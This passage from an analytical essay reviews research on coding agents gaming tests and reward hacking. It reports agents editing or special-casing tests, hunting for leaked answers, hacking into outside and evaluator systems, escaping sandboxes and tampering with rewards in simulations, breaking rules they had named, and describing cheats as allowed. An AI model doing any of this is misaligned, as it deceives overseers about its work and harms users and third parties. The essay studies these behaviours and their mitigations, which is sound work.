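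The pass rate also depends on programming skill, not just willingness to cheat. An agent that doesn't edit the tests has to understand the project well enough to pass the ordinary tests along with the altered one. Suppose two models each try to cheat on half of their tasks, but one can make the rest of the program work 80% of the time and the other 40%. They will pass 40% and 20% of the impossible tasks, so the stronger model will look twice as dishonest although it is only better at programming. This may also be why agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues had thought one might expect the opposite, and they suggest that agents need time to understand a difficult task even to cheat on it.

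Small changes to the instructions and the setup had large effects, as the table shows for the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Real bugs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Real bugs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
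| Option to stop and flag the task | Real bugs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and flag the task | Real bugs | OpenAI's o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest prompt instructed the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible here, so some of the cheating under that prompt was arguably an attempt to obey it. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time with a prompt that didn't demand that they pass the tests. The strict prompt added a few sentences telling the model to examine the tests, stop if any were wrong and not shape the code to fit them. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to the models' performance on the original contest problems.

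The option to stop let an agent submit a short phrase to end the task and ask for a human. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped OpenAI's models. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and prevented agents from editing them, though not from special-casing them. This was most useful for models like Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests.

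Models tended to cheat more when they had more tools or could retry. On the bug tasks, agents with a fuller set of tools solved more of the original tasks and also cheated on more of the impossible ones. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised their average rate of honest success from 80% to 83% and their average rate of cheating on conflicting bug tasks from 33% to 38%.

Every pass in this experiment is a violation, but it isn't always clear that the model meant to cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to replace outdated names for some database settings. It wrote code that gave priority to the outdated name, as the altered test required, and explained this as a way to stay compatible with older programs. An AI monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Their monitors caught 86%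 to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on real bugs.

### Large programs with held-out tests

In *SpecBench*, by contrast, an honest program can pass every test. Researchers at Weco AI wrote 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. They gave the agents a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The held-out tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. Each task has a reference program that passes both sets. The researchers measured each program's shortfall, the share of visible tests it passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes.

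Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller shortfalls, but even strong models fell short. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average shortfall of 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method.

This is evidence against premise 2 if a false pass means any wrong program that a user would accept. It is much weaker evidence about cheating, because a model that can't build a coherent database will have a large shortfall even if it never looks for a shortcut. The researchers sorted the programs by type of failure and found few deliberate exploits. In most failures, the features didn't work together or the program mishandled unusual cases. Weaker models produced more programs whose features didn't work together and fewer genuine solutions.

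The measure of capability is indirect too. The researchers ranked the models by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and its scores are weak evidence of programming ability. Three of the four researchers helped write the paper that introduced AIDE, one of the search methods they compared, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the results don't favor AIDE, which kept the lookup table even though it had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

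Failures were worse on tasks with longer reference programs. The 90th percentile of the shortfall, the level that one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. Length was a crude predictor, with an R² of 0.21. The largest shortfall was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000.

Part of the trend may come from thinner testing as well as difficulty. The reference programs for the long tasks were about nine times as long as those for the short tasks, but the average number of visible tests was almost the same, 54 compared with 53. That is roughly one test for every 840 lines in the long tasks and one for every 96 in the short ones. This is close to what happens when someone gives a better agent a bigger project and writes about as many tests as before.

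As agents kept revising their programs, the typical shortfall never disappeared, and the worst shortfalls often grew. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix to *SpecBench*, found a clearer effect. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, and the researchers checked whether the changes also sped up the training of a complete model. The gap between the apparent and real success rates rose from 26 percentage points after 10 rounds of revision to 58 after 100. Some of these failures were probably genuine improvements to the small pieces of code that made no difference to the complete model.

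That earlier study also gives little support to the idea that some models are generally more prone to exploit checks than others. On the graphics tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest exploit rate of the three models, at 84%, and GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest, at 71%. On a set of ten algorithm problems the order was reversed, with GPT-5.1-Codex at 56% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 33%. The second ranking is uncertain because there were so few problems and the results varied a lot between runs.

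The researchers also tried adding combined tests to the visible set. This cut the shortfall from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task and changed little on several other tasks. It increased the shortfall by 25 points on the C compiler, because the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on closely connected code. The extra tests helped when the agent could build the right thing but had no incentive to.

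Another case in *SpecBench* shows why a competent model can still miss requirements that its tests don't cover. Under constant human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 built a 186,000-line C compiler that passed all of the more than 900 programs in a standard test suite. The compiler failed about 50 of the compiler task's 299 held-out tests, almost all because it accepted programs with errors that a C compiler is supposed to reject. It passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so neither the model nor its supervisors got any signal that error checks were missing.

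### Cheating on the hardest problems

An agent that can solve a problem honestly has little reason to look for another way to pass. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models problems they hadn't seen before, with no copy of the answer within reach. Nearly every model still looked for one in the project's history and, in some cases, then searched the rest of the machine. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, which fits this reasoning, though the models differed a lot in how often they tried and how far they went.

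The two studies counted different things, which explains why Gui found more cheating on harder problems and Zhong and colleagues found more on easier ones. Gui counted attempts to cheat on problems that had honest solutions, so difficulty gave the agents a reason to cheat. Zhong and colleagues counted successful cheating on tasks that had no honest solution. Their agents had the same reason to cheat on every task, and difficulty only made the cheating less likely to succeed.

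Gui argues that the behaviour is a learned shortcut rather than a sign of intelligence, and that models picked it up during reinforcement learning in environments that leaked the answer, where looking for it earned reward. If so, a developer could train an equally strong model that didn't do it, and the risk would depend more on a model's training history than on its strength. The results fit this explanation, but they are also consistent with models trying anything they can think of when stuck, regardless of what they encountered in training.

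Gabor and colleagues found a similar split within one benchmark. The three commercial agents hard-coded answers on at most 2.1% of the ordinary contest problems, but on 22% to 44% of the nine problems with faulty or ambiguous tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, reward hacking became rarer on both kinds of problem as capability rose. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often on the ambiguous ones. The researchers can't rule out that the decline appears partly because better models hack only on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

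### Learning how the check works

A model can exploit a check on purpose only if it has some idea of what the check will accept. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied how models acquire this idea. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on contest problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. They used a fuller set of tests, held out of training, to check which programs were correct. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the fuller ones.

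During training, the researchers repeatedly showed each model a fixed set of such hacks. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether a limited check would accept it, and how it could pass that check while being wrong. Two AI judges graded the answers. The model's understanding score was the share of programs for which it answered all three questions well.

| Model size (parameters) | Understanding score | Hack rate after training |
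|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which hacking appears only once a model is large enough to understand the check. Three sizes, with none between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, can't distinguish a threshold from a steady rise. The two larger models also may not be directly comparable. The 7-billion figure matches the one reported for a version without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), while the 14-billion figures match the main run, which used an instruction-tuned version. With instruction tuning, the 7-billion model scored 0.74, close to the 14-billion model's 0.78. But the difference between the smallest model and the others is too large for instruction tuning to explain.

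In the main run, the model also came to understand the check before it began hacking it frequently. It first became able to judge whether programs were correct, then to predict what the check would accept, and by about step 103 to explain how a wrong program could pass. Frequent hacking began around step 164. This order makes it plausible that stronger models are more dangerous partly because they understand the check. In a further experiment, the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this understanding, and the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points while the model's ordinary coding ability stayed about the same. The effect wasn't limited to hacking, since honest programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the fuller ones also became less common.

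A model can understand a test without exploiting it. The instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had the highest understanding score in the comparison, 0.82, but it hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of about its size. When Beigi and colleagues switched the main model to the fuller tests partway through training, its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, while its understanding score hardly changed. When they switched back to the incomplete tests, the model was hacking frequently again after 22 steps.

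### Why the results seem to disagree

The table compares the experiments that varied the strength of the model.

| Experiment | Could honest work pass or score well? | What the researchers measured | Result for stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Yes, but exploiting the flaw could score higher | True reward after training | Worse in five of nine cases |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Difference between proxy score and true score | About the same |
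| Zhong and colleagues | No | Passes that broke the instructions | More overall, but fewer for newer Claude models |
| *SpecBench* | Yes | Failures on held-out tests | Fewer |
| Beigi and colleagues | Yes | Hacks after training against the check | More |

The share of accepted work that is wrong is $f/(c+f)$, where $c$ is the chance that a model produces correct work that passes and $f$ is the chance that it produces wrong work that passes. This formula helps to reconcile these results. Zhong and colleagues deliberately use impossible tasks, so $c$ is zero, all accepted work is wrong, and their cheating rate shows how large $f$ is. *SpecBench* comes closer to measuring the whole fraction, because nearly all work passes its visible tests and it measures how much of that work is correct. A stronger model can therefore do worse on impossible tasks and better on possible ones.

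Suppose a model tries an honest solution first and, if that fails, produces a false pass with probability $g$, which covers both deliberate shortcuts and mistakes that the tests miss. If the honest solution succeeds with probability $c$, the overall probability of a false pass is $f = (1-c)g$. In this made-up example, the newer model is better at honest work but also more likely to produce a false pass when honest work fails.

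| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success on ordinary tasks, $c$ | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of a false pass after an honest failure, $g$ | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong share of accepted work on ordinary tasks | 11.8% | 5.3% |
| False passes on impossible tasks | 20% | 50% |

The newer model looks two and a half times as bad as the older one on the impossible tasks, but a user is better off with it for ordinary work because it rarely fails there.

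The comparison changes if people give the newer model harder work. Suppose they raise the difficulty until it succeeds honestly only 60% of the time, as the older model did. Then 25% of its accepted work is wrong, more than twice the older model's share. The check is no worse, but the newer model again fails often, and when it fails it is better than the older model at getting past the check.

That result depends on $g$, which competence doesn't determine. If better training or instructions brought the newer model's $g$ down to 5%, only 3.2% of its accepted work on the harder tasks would be wrong. Instructions such as the strict prompt and the option to stop can sometimes reduce cheating greatly without making the model less capable. On the real bugs, however, GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the conflicting tasks with the strict prompt, so wording alone may not be enough.

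The formula doesn't cover the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment, because they kept raising an open-ended score instead of stopping at the first acceptable result. The outcome therefore depended on which behaviour scored highest. When that behaviour was bad, larger networks were better at finding it, even though honest driving also scored fairly well. Beigi and colleagues saw something similar in training. Their main model's pass rate on the fuller tests rose to 49% and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%.

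Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule. On tasks that a model can already do, greater competence usually makes accepted work more reliable, even when the tests are just as incomplete. The premise has better support where honest work rarely or never passes, and where training strongly optimizes a score that is highest for bad behaviour. The premise also requires that the model remain willing to exploit gaps in the tests, or at least make mistakes that the tests keep missing.

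People who use coding agents most need to know how quickly the work gets harder as the models improve. None of these experiments gave each model tasks matched to its ability and measured how much of the accepted work was wrong.

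## When exploited gaps become dangerous

Almost none of the false passes in those experiments hurt anyone, because nobody used the programs for anything. Premise 3 is that some false passes are dangerous, which could happen in three ways. Someone may rely on work that is wrong. An agent may do damage while it is trying to pass. Or a developer may reward false passes in training, so that the model learns the habit and carries it into other work.

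### Wrong work that someone relies on

Even a low rate of false passes produces many of them at high volume. If 0.8% of accepted tasks are false passes, a million accepted tasks contain 8,000 of them. If one false pass in 10,000 causes serious harm, the expected number of serious cases is 0.8, and the chance of at least one is about 55%. If one in 100 does, the expected number is 80. If all the tasks are contest problems, where a false pass causes no serious harm, the expected number is zero at any volume.

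A better model can therefore make each piece of work safer while the total harm rises. If a new model halves the rate of false passes to 0.4% and people give it ten times as many tasks, the number of false passes grows from 8,000 to 40,000. The increase may still be acceptable, because the extra work has value and human programmers also write bugs that pass their tests.

Whether any of the 8,000 matters depends on what the work controls, whether someone notices the fault in time, and whether the damage can be undone. The lookup table in *SpecBench* failed every held-out test, so a user would probably discover the problem on the first new input. A program that fails on one input in a million could run for years before anyone noticed, so the most blatant cheats may be among the least dangerous false passes. Rarity also offers less protection if an attacker can choose the input, as with the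 overflow tests that compilers deleted. If a thousand programs contain the same faulty function, they may all fail on the same day, along with any backup system that uses it.

### Damage done while trying to pass

A check on finished work usually doesn't cover how the agent produced it, so an agent can do harm while producing an answer, whether or not the answer passes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

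If METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is right about the motive, giving more weight to their score than to an outside company's interests was enough to lead the agents to attack Hugging Face, without any hostility towards it. The specification lacked a limit on where the agents could act, so a more detailed description of a correct answer would not have protected Hugging Face. The attack also required competence, as catastrophes do in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

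Anthropic reported three incidents of its own that month, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had internet access because of a configuration mistake, although their instructions said they had none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation with two parts. The models may have interpreted signs that the systems were real in a way that let them keep believing in a simulation. They were also willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. (Misalignment means that a model pursues ends its developer did not intend.)

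These incidents don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do something similar. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking for these tests, the tasks rewarded persistence in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run such tests many thousands of times.

Giving an agent an impossible task seems to be one situation to avoid. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents often look for other ways to finish when a task is impossible. Zhong and colleagues studied the same situation using contradictory tests, but the worst their agents did was write bad code or edit a test file. An agent with network access and hacking skills could do more harm.

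### Training that rewards the shortcut

Developers use checks to decide which behaviour to reinforce, so a false pass in training can affect far more than one task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of false passes was enough to start a habit of cheating. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It could edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so it could cheat by changing the target or making the test always pass.

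The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as developers commonly do, kept the ones that passed. About 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept, or roughly 190, were cheats. The model had produced these on its own, as it sometimes did when it couldn't find a real solution. The filter couldn't remove them because it used the same check they had exploited.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning against this check. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they started directly with reinforcement learning. When the others first learned from the o4-mini solutions, several began to cheat within 100 training steps. Two cheated at rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Llama 3.1 8B learned from the same solutions, but its rate stayed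 near zero. All these models were small and could rewrite their own test, so the rates may not apply to large commercial models. But any developer who filters solutions with an incomplete check risks keeping false passes in the training data.

A more serious possibility is that a model that learns to cheat on tests also starts to behave badly in other ways. Anthropic researchers reported this effect in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. In one version, prompts gave the model hints about the available hacks, and in another it learned about them from specially written training documents. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning and tested it for wider misalignment. Because Anthropic's models and training methods are private, an outside team rebuilt both versions with openly available models. It titled its report *(Some)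 Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and the "(Some)" is a good reason not to treat the effect as universal.

In its August 2026 experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own real training environments that a model had hacked in at least one real training run or that reviewers had found to be hackable. It then tested the model in simulations where another language model invented the results of every action. Some simulations drew on the Hugging Face attack and on unauthorized actions that Claude had taken in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attack simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and other companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons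 if that satisfied a grader.

Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change, but weaker evidence about normal training, which would mix flawed environments with many sound ones. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix, for problems that also included broken tasks and misconfiguration. The post doesn't report how often the trained model did each of these things. Anthropic also says that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment.

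The company also describes a milder case from a real training run. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The habit had apparently spread from other tasks whose prompts did include a reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, though neither habit was dangerous.

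Other researchers have found less spread from hacking to broader misalignment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both learned to hack reliably and kept doing so in new, differently structured environments, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but neither became egregiously misaligned. The training used only reinforcement learning, without the training documents used in one version of Anthropic's 2025 study, which may explain part of the difference. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a research group that couldn't produce high rates of hacking in any training run it could feasibly study. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy solutions that passed a weak test.

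So cheating seems to transfer to other coding tasks more reliably than it leads to worse behaviour. If the worse behaviour arises because a model learns to see itself as a rule-breaker, a developer might prevent it by telling the model during training that hacking is allowed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes one prompt that describes hacking as helpful, aligned behaviour in this case and another that describes it as something only dangerously misaligned AIs would do.

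*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with aligned behaviour. The model then learned to hack 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. This doesn't show that permission in the prompt would also fail, because an instruction about the current task may affect a model differently from training on general documents.

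### Copying an accepted shortcut

A false pass can also spread without training if other agents see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and wrote down each design and prediction beforehand. Each task came from *ImpossibleBench* and had a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade special-casing. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

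When Vaid's agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which showed whether the automated check had accepted or rejected each one. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. The teammates were live agents, so cheats probably appeared first on problems where cheating was easy, and later agents would have found it easy there too. Vaid avoided this problem in another experiment by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained.

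| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high starting rate of cheating for gpt-5.6-luna probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not given the sentence. The sentence only described how the check worked, but agents seem to have taken it as permission to cheat.

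Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that the record shows agents how to cheat and also makes cheating seem permitted, since a teammate's cheat is an example of code that passes a test no honest program can pass. On a task with an honest solution, agents would have less reason to copy the cheat, so cheating would probably spread less.

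Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will resist cheating.

The cheating did not always last, either. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels. Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

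Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but an unplanted one has spread in a similar way. According to the news site tbreak, researchers at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. One agent found a hole in the proof checker, and fake proofs spread through a shared library to all the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and complained about them without human prompting. The 0.8% calculation treats the failure rate as fixed, so it doesn't capture cases like this, where a single gap affected many problems before anyone could repair the checker.

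### How realistic the evidence is

Researchers usually study reward hacking where it can do no damage, so a mostly harmless record is weak evidence of what the same behaviour would do with more at stake. However, many though not all of the most alarming results come from situations that researchers built to produce them. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests, and their cases still include the fusion controller that strained its reactor.

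In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) propose grading evidence by whether a study measures what it claims to measure, covers all of the relevant behaviour, and has findings that would hold in real use. They applied these criteria to 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to a loss of human control. They graded reward hacking "weakly plausible". This grade, which is not an estimate of probability, means that the evidence supports the concern but has significant limitations.

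That grade rests on two studies. In one, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. Further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it. The other study found reasoning models gaming their specifications, but Uuk and colleagues had doubts about its prompts. No study of any of the eight properties received the top mark for realism. The reviewers also warn that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results.

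Their search ended in August 2025, so they did not grade any of the newer experiments, but the same questions apply. Vaid measured cheating cleanly, because models could pass only by breaking the rules, but every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and the cheats did no harm outside the experiment. Anthropic's 80 environments came from real training, so that half of its experiment is more realistic, but the harmful actions took place only in simulation. The July break-ins affected real systems, so they support the weak form of premise 3, that trying to satisfy a check can sometimes lead to real harm. They are not enough to estimate how often it will.

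Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours realistically without taking irresponsible risks. A low grade for realism is therefore a poor reason to conclude that the danger is small.

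## Whether a model that grasps the intention needs less written down

Even if some false passes are dangerous, experts may not need longer specifications to prevent them. A stronger model may be the easier remedy that premise 4 rules out, because a model that understands people better can work out what they want without reading it in the specification. For instance, it presumably knows that someone who asks for a compiler doesn't want a lookup table. If this understanding keeps improving, experts could write less for each new model and still get what they meant.

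### Unwritten terms in contracts

People already rely on this kind of understanding when they hire each other. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract. Economists call a contract complete if it sets the worker's reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts are rarely complete. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop. Nobody can think of every case, and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes effort. Sometimes the parties leave a term out on purpose, because they or a court will know more when the question comes up.

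Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns reward only for the boxes. Later, a vase stands in its path, and the robot has no reason to go around it. A person paid per box would avoid the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases. They explain this by the contract's implied terms. The worker knows that she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed of breaking it. Courts and custom fill the gaps in the contract, as both sides expect when they agree to it.

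If a model could fill gaps in the same way, a specification would need to cover only what is unusual about the task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need something like this. They think giving the model a fixed list of norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so the model would have to predict how the people concerned would judge each case. For example, breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but it may be unacceptable again if those patients believe the vase is sacred.

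Experts still have to write some things down. A model can learn from its training text how people usually feel about broken vases, but somebody has to tell it that a particular vase is sacred, unless it can find that out itself. Custom also helps less with new kinds of work, because people haven't yet settled what is acceptable.

Another advantage of human contracts is that someone usually notices the broken vase and complains. But the check has already accepted a false pass, so there may be no complaint for a court to decide. A worker's conscience can restrain her even when nobody is watching, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building an equivalent into AI systems. The system would predict whether people would judge an action wrongful and count that judgment as a loss. General competence should improve the prediction, but it doesn't determine how much weight the system gives the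 loss.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen models recognize a rule and then break it. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, and each task limits what the model may attack and how. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside those limits or doing something the rules forbid. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some.

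In one test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service, and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage. AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Some models explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable. A better understanding of the rules would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had already identified the problem.

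Other cases may have been misunderstandings. When AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed. Clearer instructions could help a model that has misread the limits of its task, but not one that has read them correctly and ignores them. It is hard to tell which problem is more common, because models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any about the action in question.

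If better understanding reliably led to better conduct, more capable models should cheat less. AISI found no clear trend in either direction and concluded that a model's training matters a great deal, as well as its capability. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, also describes the results as mixed on whether more capable models hack more often, although their hacks are more sophisticated. These findings count against the objection, and equally against the view that cheating rises automatically with capability.

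### How much weight the check carries

Wang and Huang represent the difference between knowing and acting with a single number, λ, which ranges from 0 to 1. Let $w_i$ be the importance that the designer gives to quality $i$ of the work, and let $r_i$ be the weight that the check gives it. The agent behaves as if the quality's weight were

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the check measures it,} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

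An agent with λ close to 1 acts almost entirely to satisfy the check, while one with λ close to 0 has internalized the designer's aims and would do nearly the same work without a check. Because λ describes behaviour, an agent could know every $w_i$ exactly and still have a λ of 0.9. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

They claim that lowering λ and measuring more qualities are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. If the check misses most qualities, they argue, only the agent's own concern makes it work on the missed ones, so strengthening that concern helps a lot. If the agent already wants to do the right thing, they argue that measuring more qualities removes the remaining distortion without adding any. They conclude that developers should improve training and checks together.

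If they are right, fuller specifications become more valuable as models become better disposed, which would support premise 4. However, the two parts of the explanation conflict. The first implies that the agent's own concern matters most when the check is poor, so a good disposition can substitute for a good check. The formula they give for their claim also describes substitutes. It is

$$\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \kappa\,\partial \lambda} > 0,$$

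where $\mathcal{L}$ is the value lost and $\kappa$ is the share of qualities the check misses. A positive sign means that missing a quality does more harm when the agent cares more about the check. Wang and Huang don't prove this formula.

The earlier example of an agent dividing its effort among 100 equally important qualities shows the same pattern. The table shows what share of the achievable value is lost to misdirected effort, assuming the check correctly weights each quality it measures.

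| λ | Loss with 50 qualities measured | Loss with 90 measured | Benefit of measuring 40 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.6% | 4.1% | 18.5 points |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 1.2% | 3.9 points |
| 0.1 | 0.14% | 0.05% | 0.09 points |

Experts would spend the same number of hours specifying the 40 extra qualities in each row, but the benefit is about 200 times as large in the first row as in the last. So in this model, the objection to premise 4 is correct as long as λ falls when models improve. Fuller specifications would still help better models, but much less than they help weaker ones.

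The model may be too optimistic about real work for two reasons. It treats failure as gradual neglect of some qualities, so it leaves out single actions that can do serious harm, such as breaking into another company's computers. It also uses the same λ for every quality, although Wang and Huang expect an agent to internalize old requirements while new tools bring requirements it hasn't internalized.

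A developer can also influence λ by making the check matter less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists' example of a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and therefore spends too little time on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can work better because it doesn't reward neglecting what the tests leave out. The same reasoning suggests that strong rewards for passing a test suite may weaken any concern a model has for the rest of the work.

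### Two tests with very different results

Late in 2026, two groups published comparisons of how often leading models cheat. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Its results for reward hacking come from 25 scenarios. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, created CheatBench, a test with tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, programming and professional analysis. According to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, each task came with a planted file containing the answer, and the instructions didn't expressly forbid using it.

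| Developer | Reward hacking in Gray Swan's tracker | Cheating in CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 48.2% (an earlier Astra) |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 5% to 100%, depending on the type of task (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) |
| Google | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | – |

Gray Swan's figures show that some models rarely exploit the gaps in a check. The seven best-ranked models were from OpenAI and Anthropic, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. The differences are much too large for general capability to plausibly explain them, so training probably matters too.

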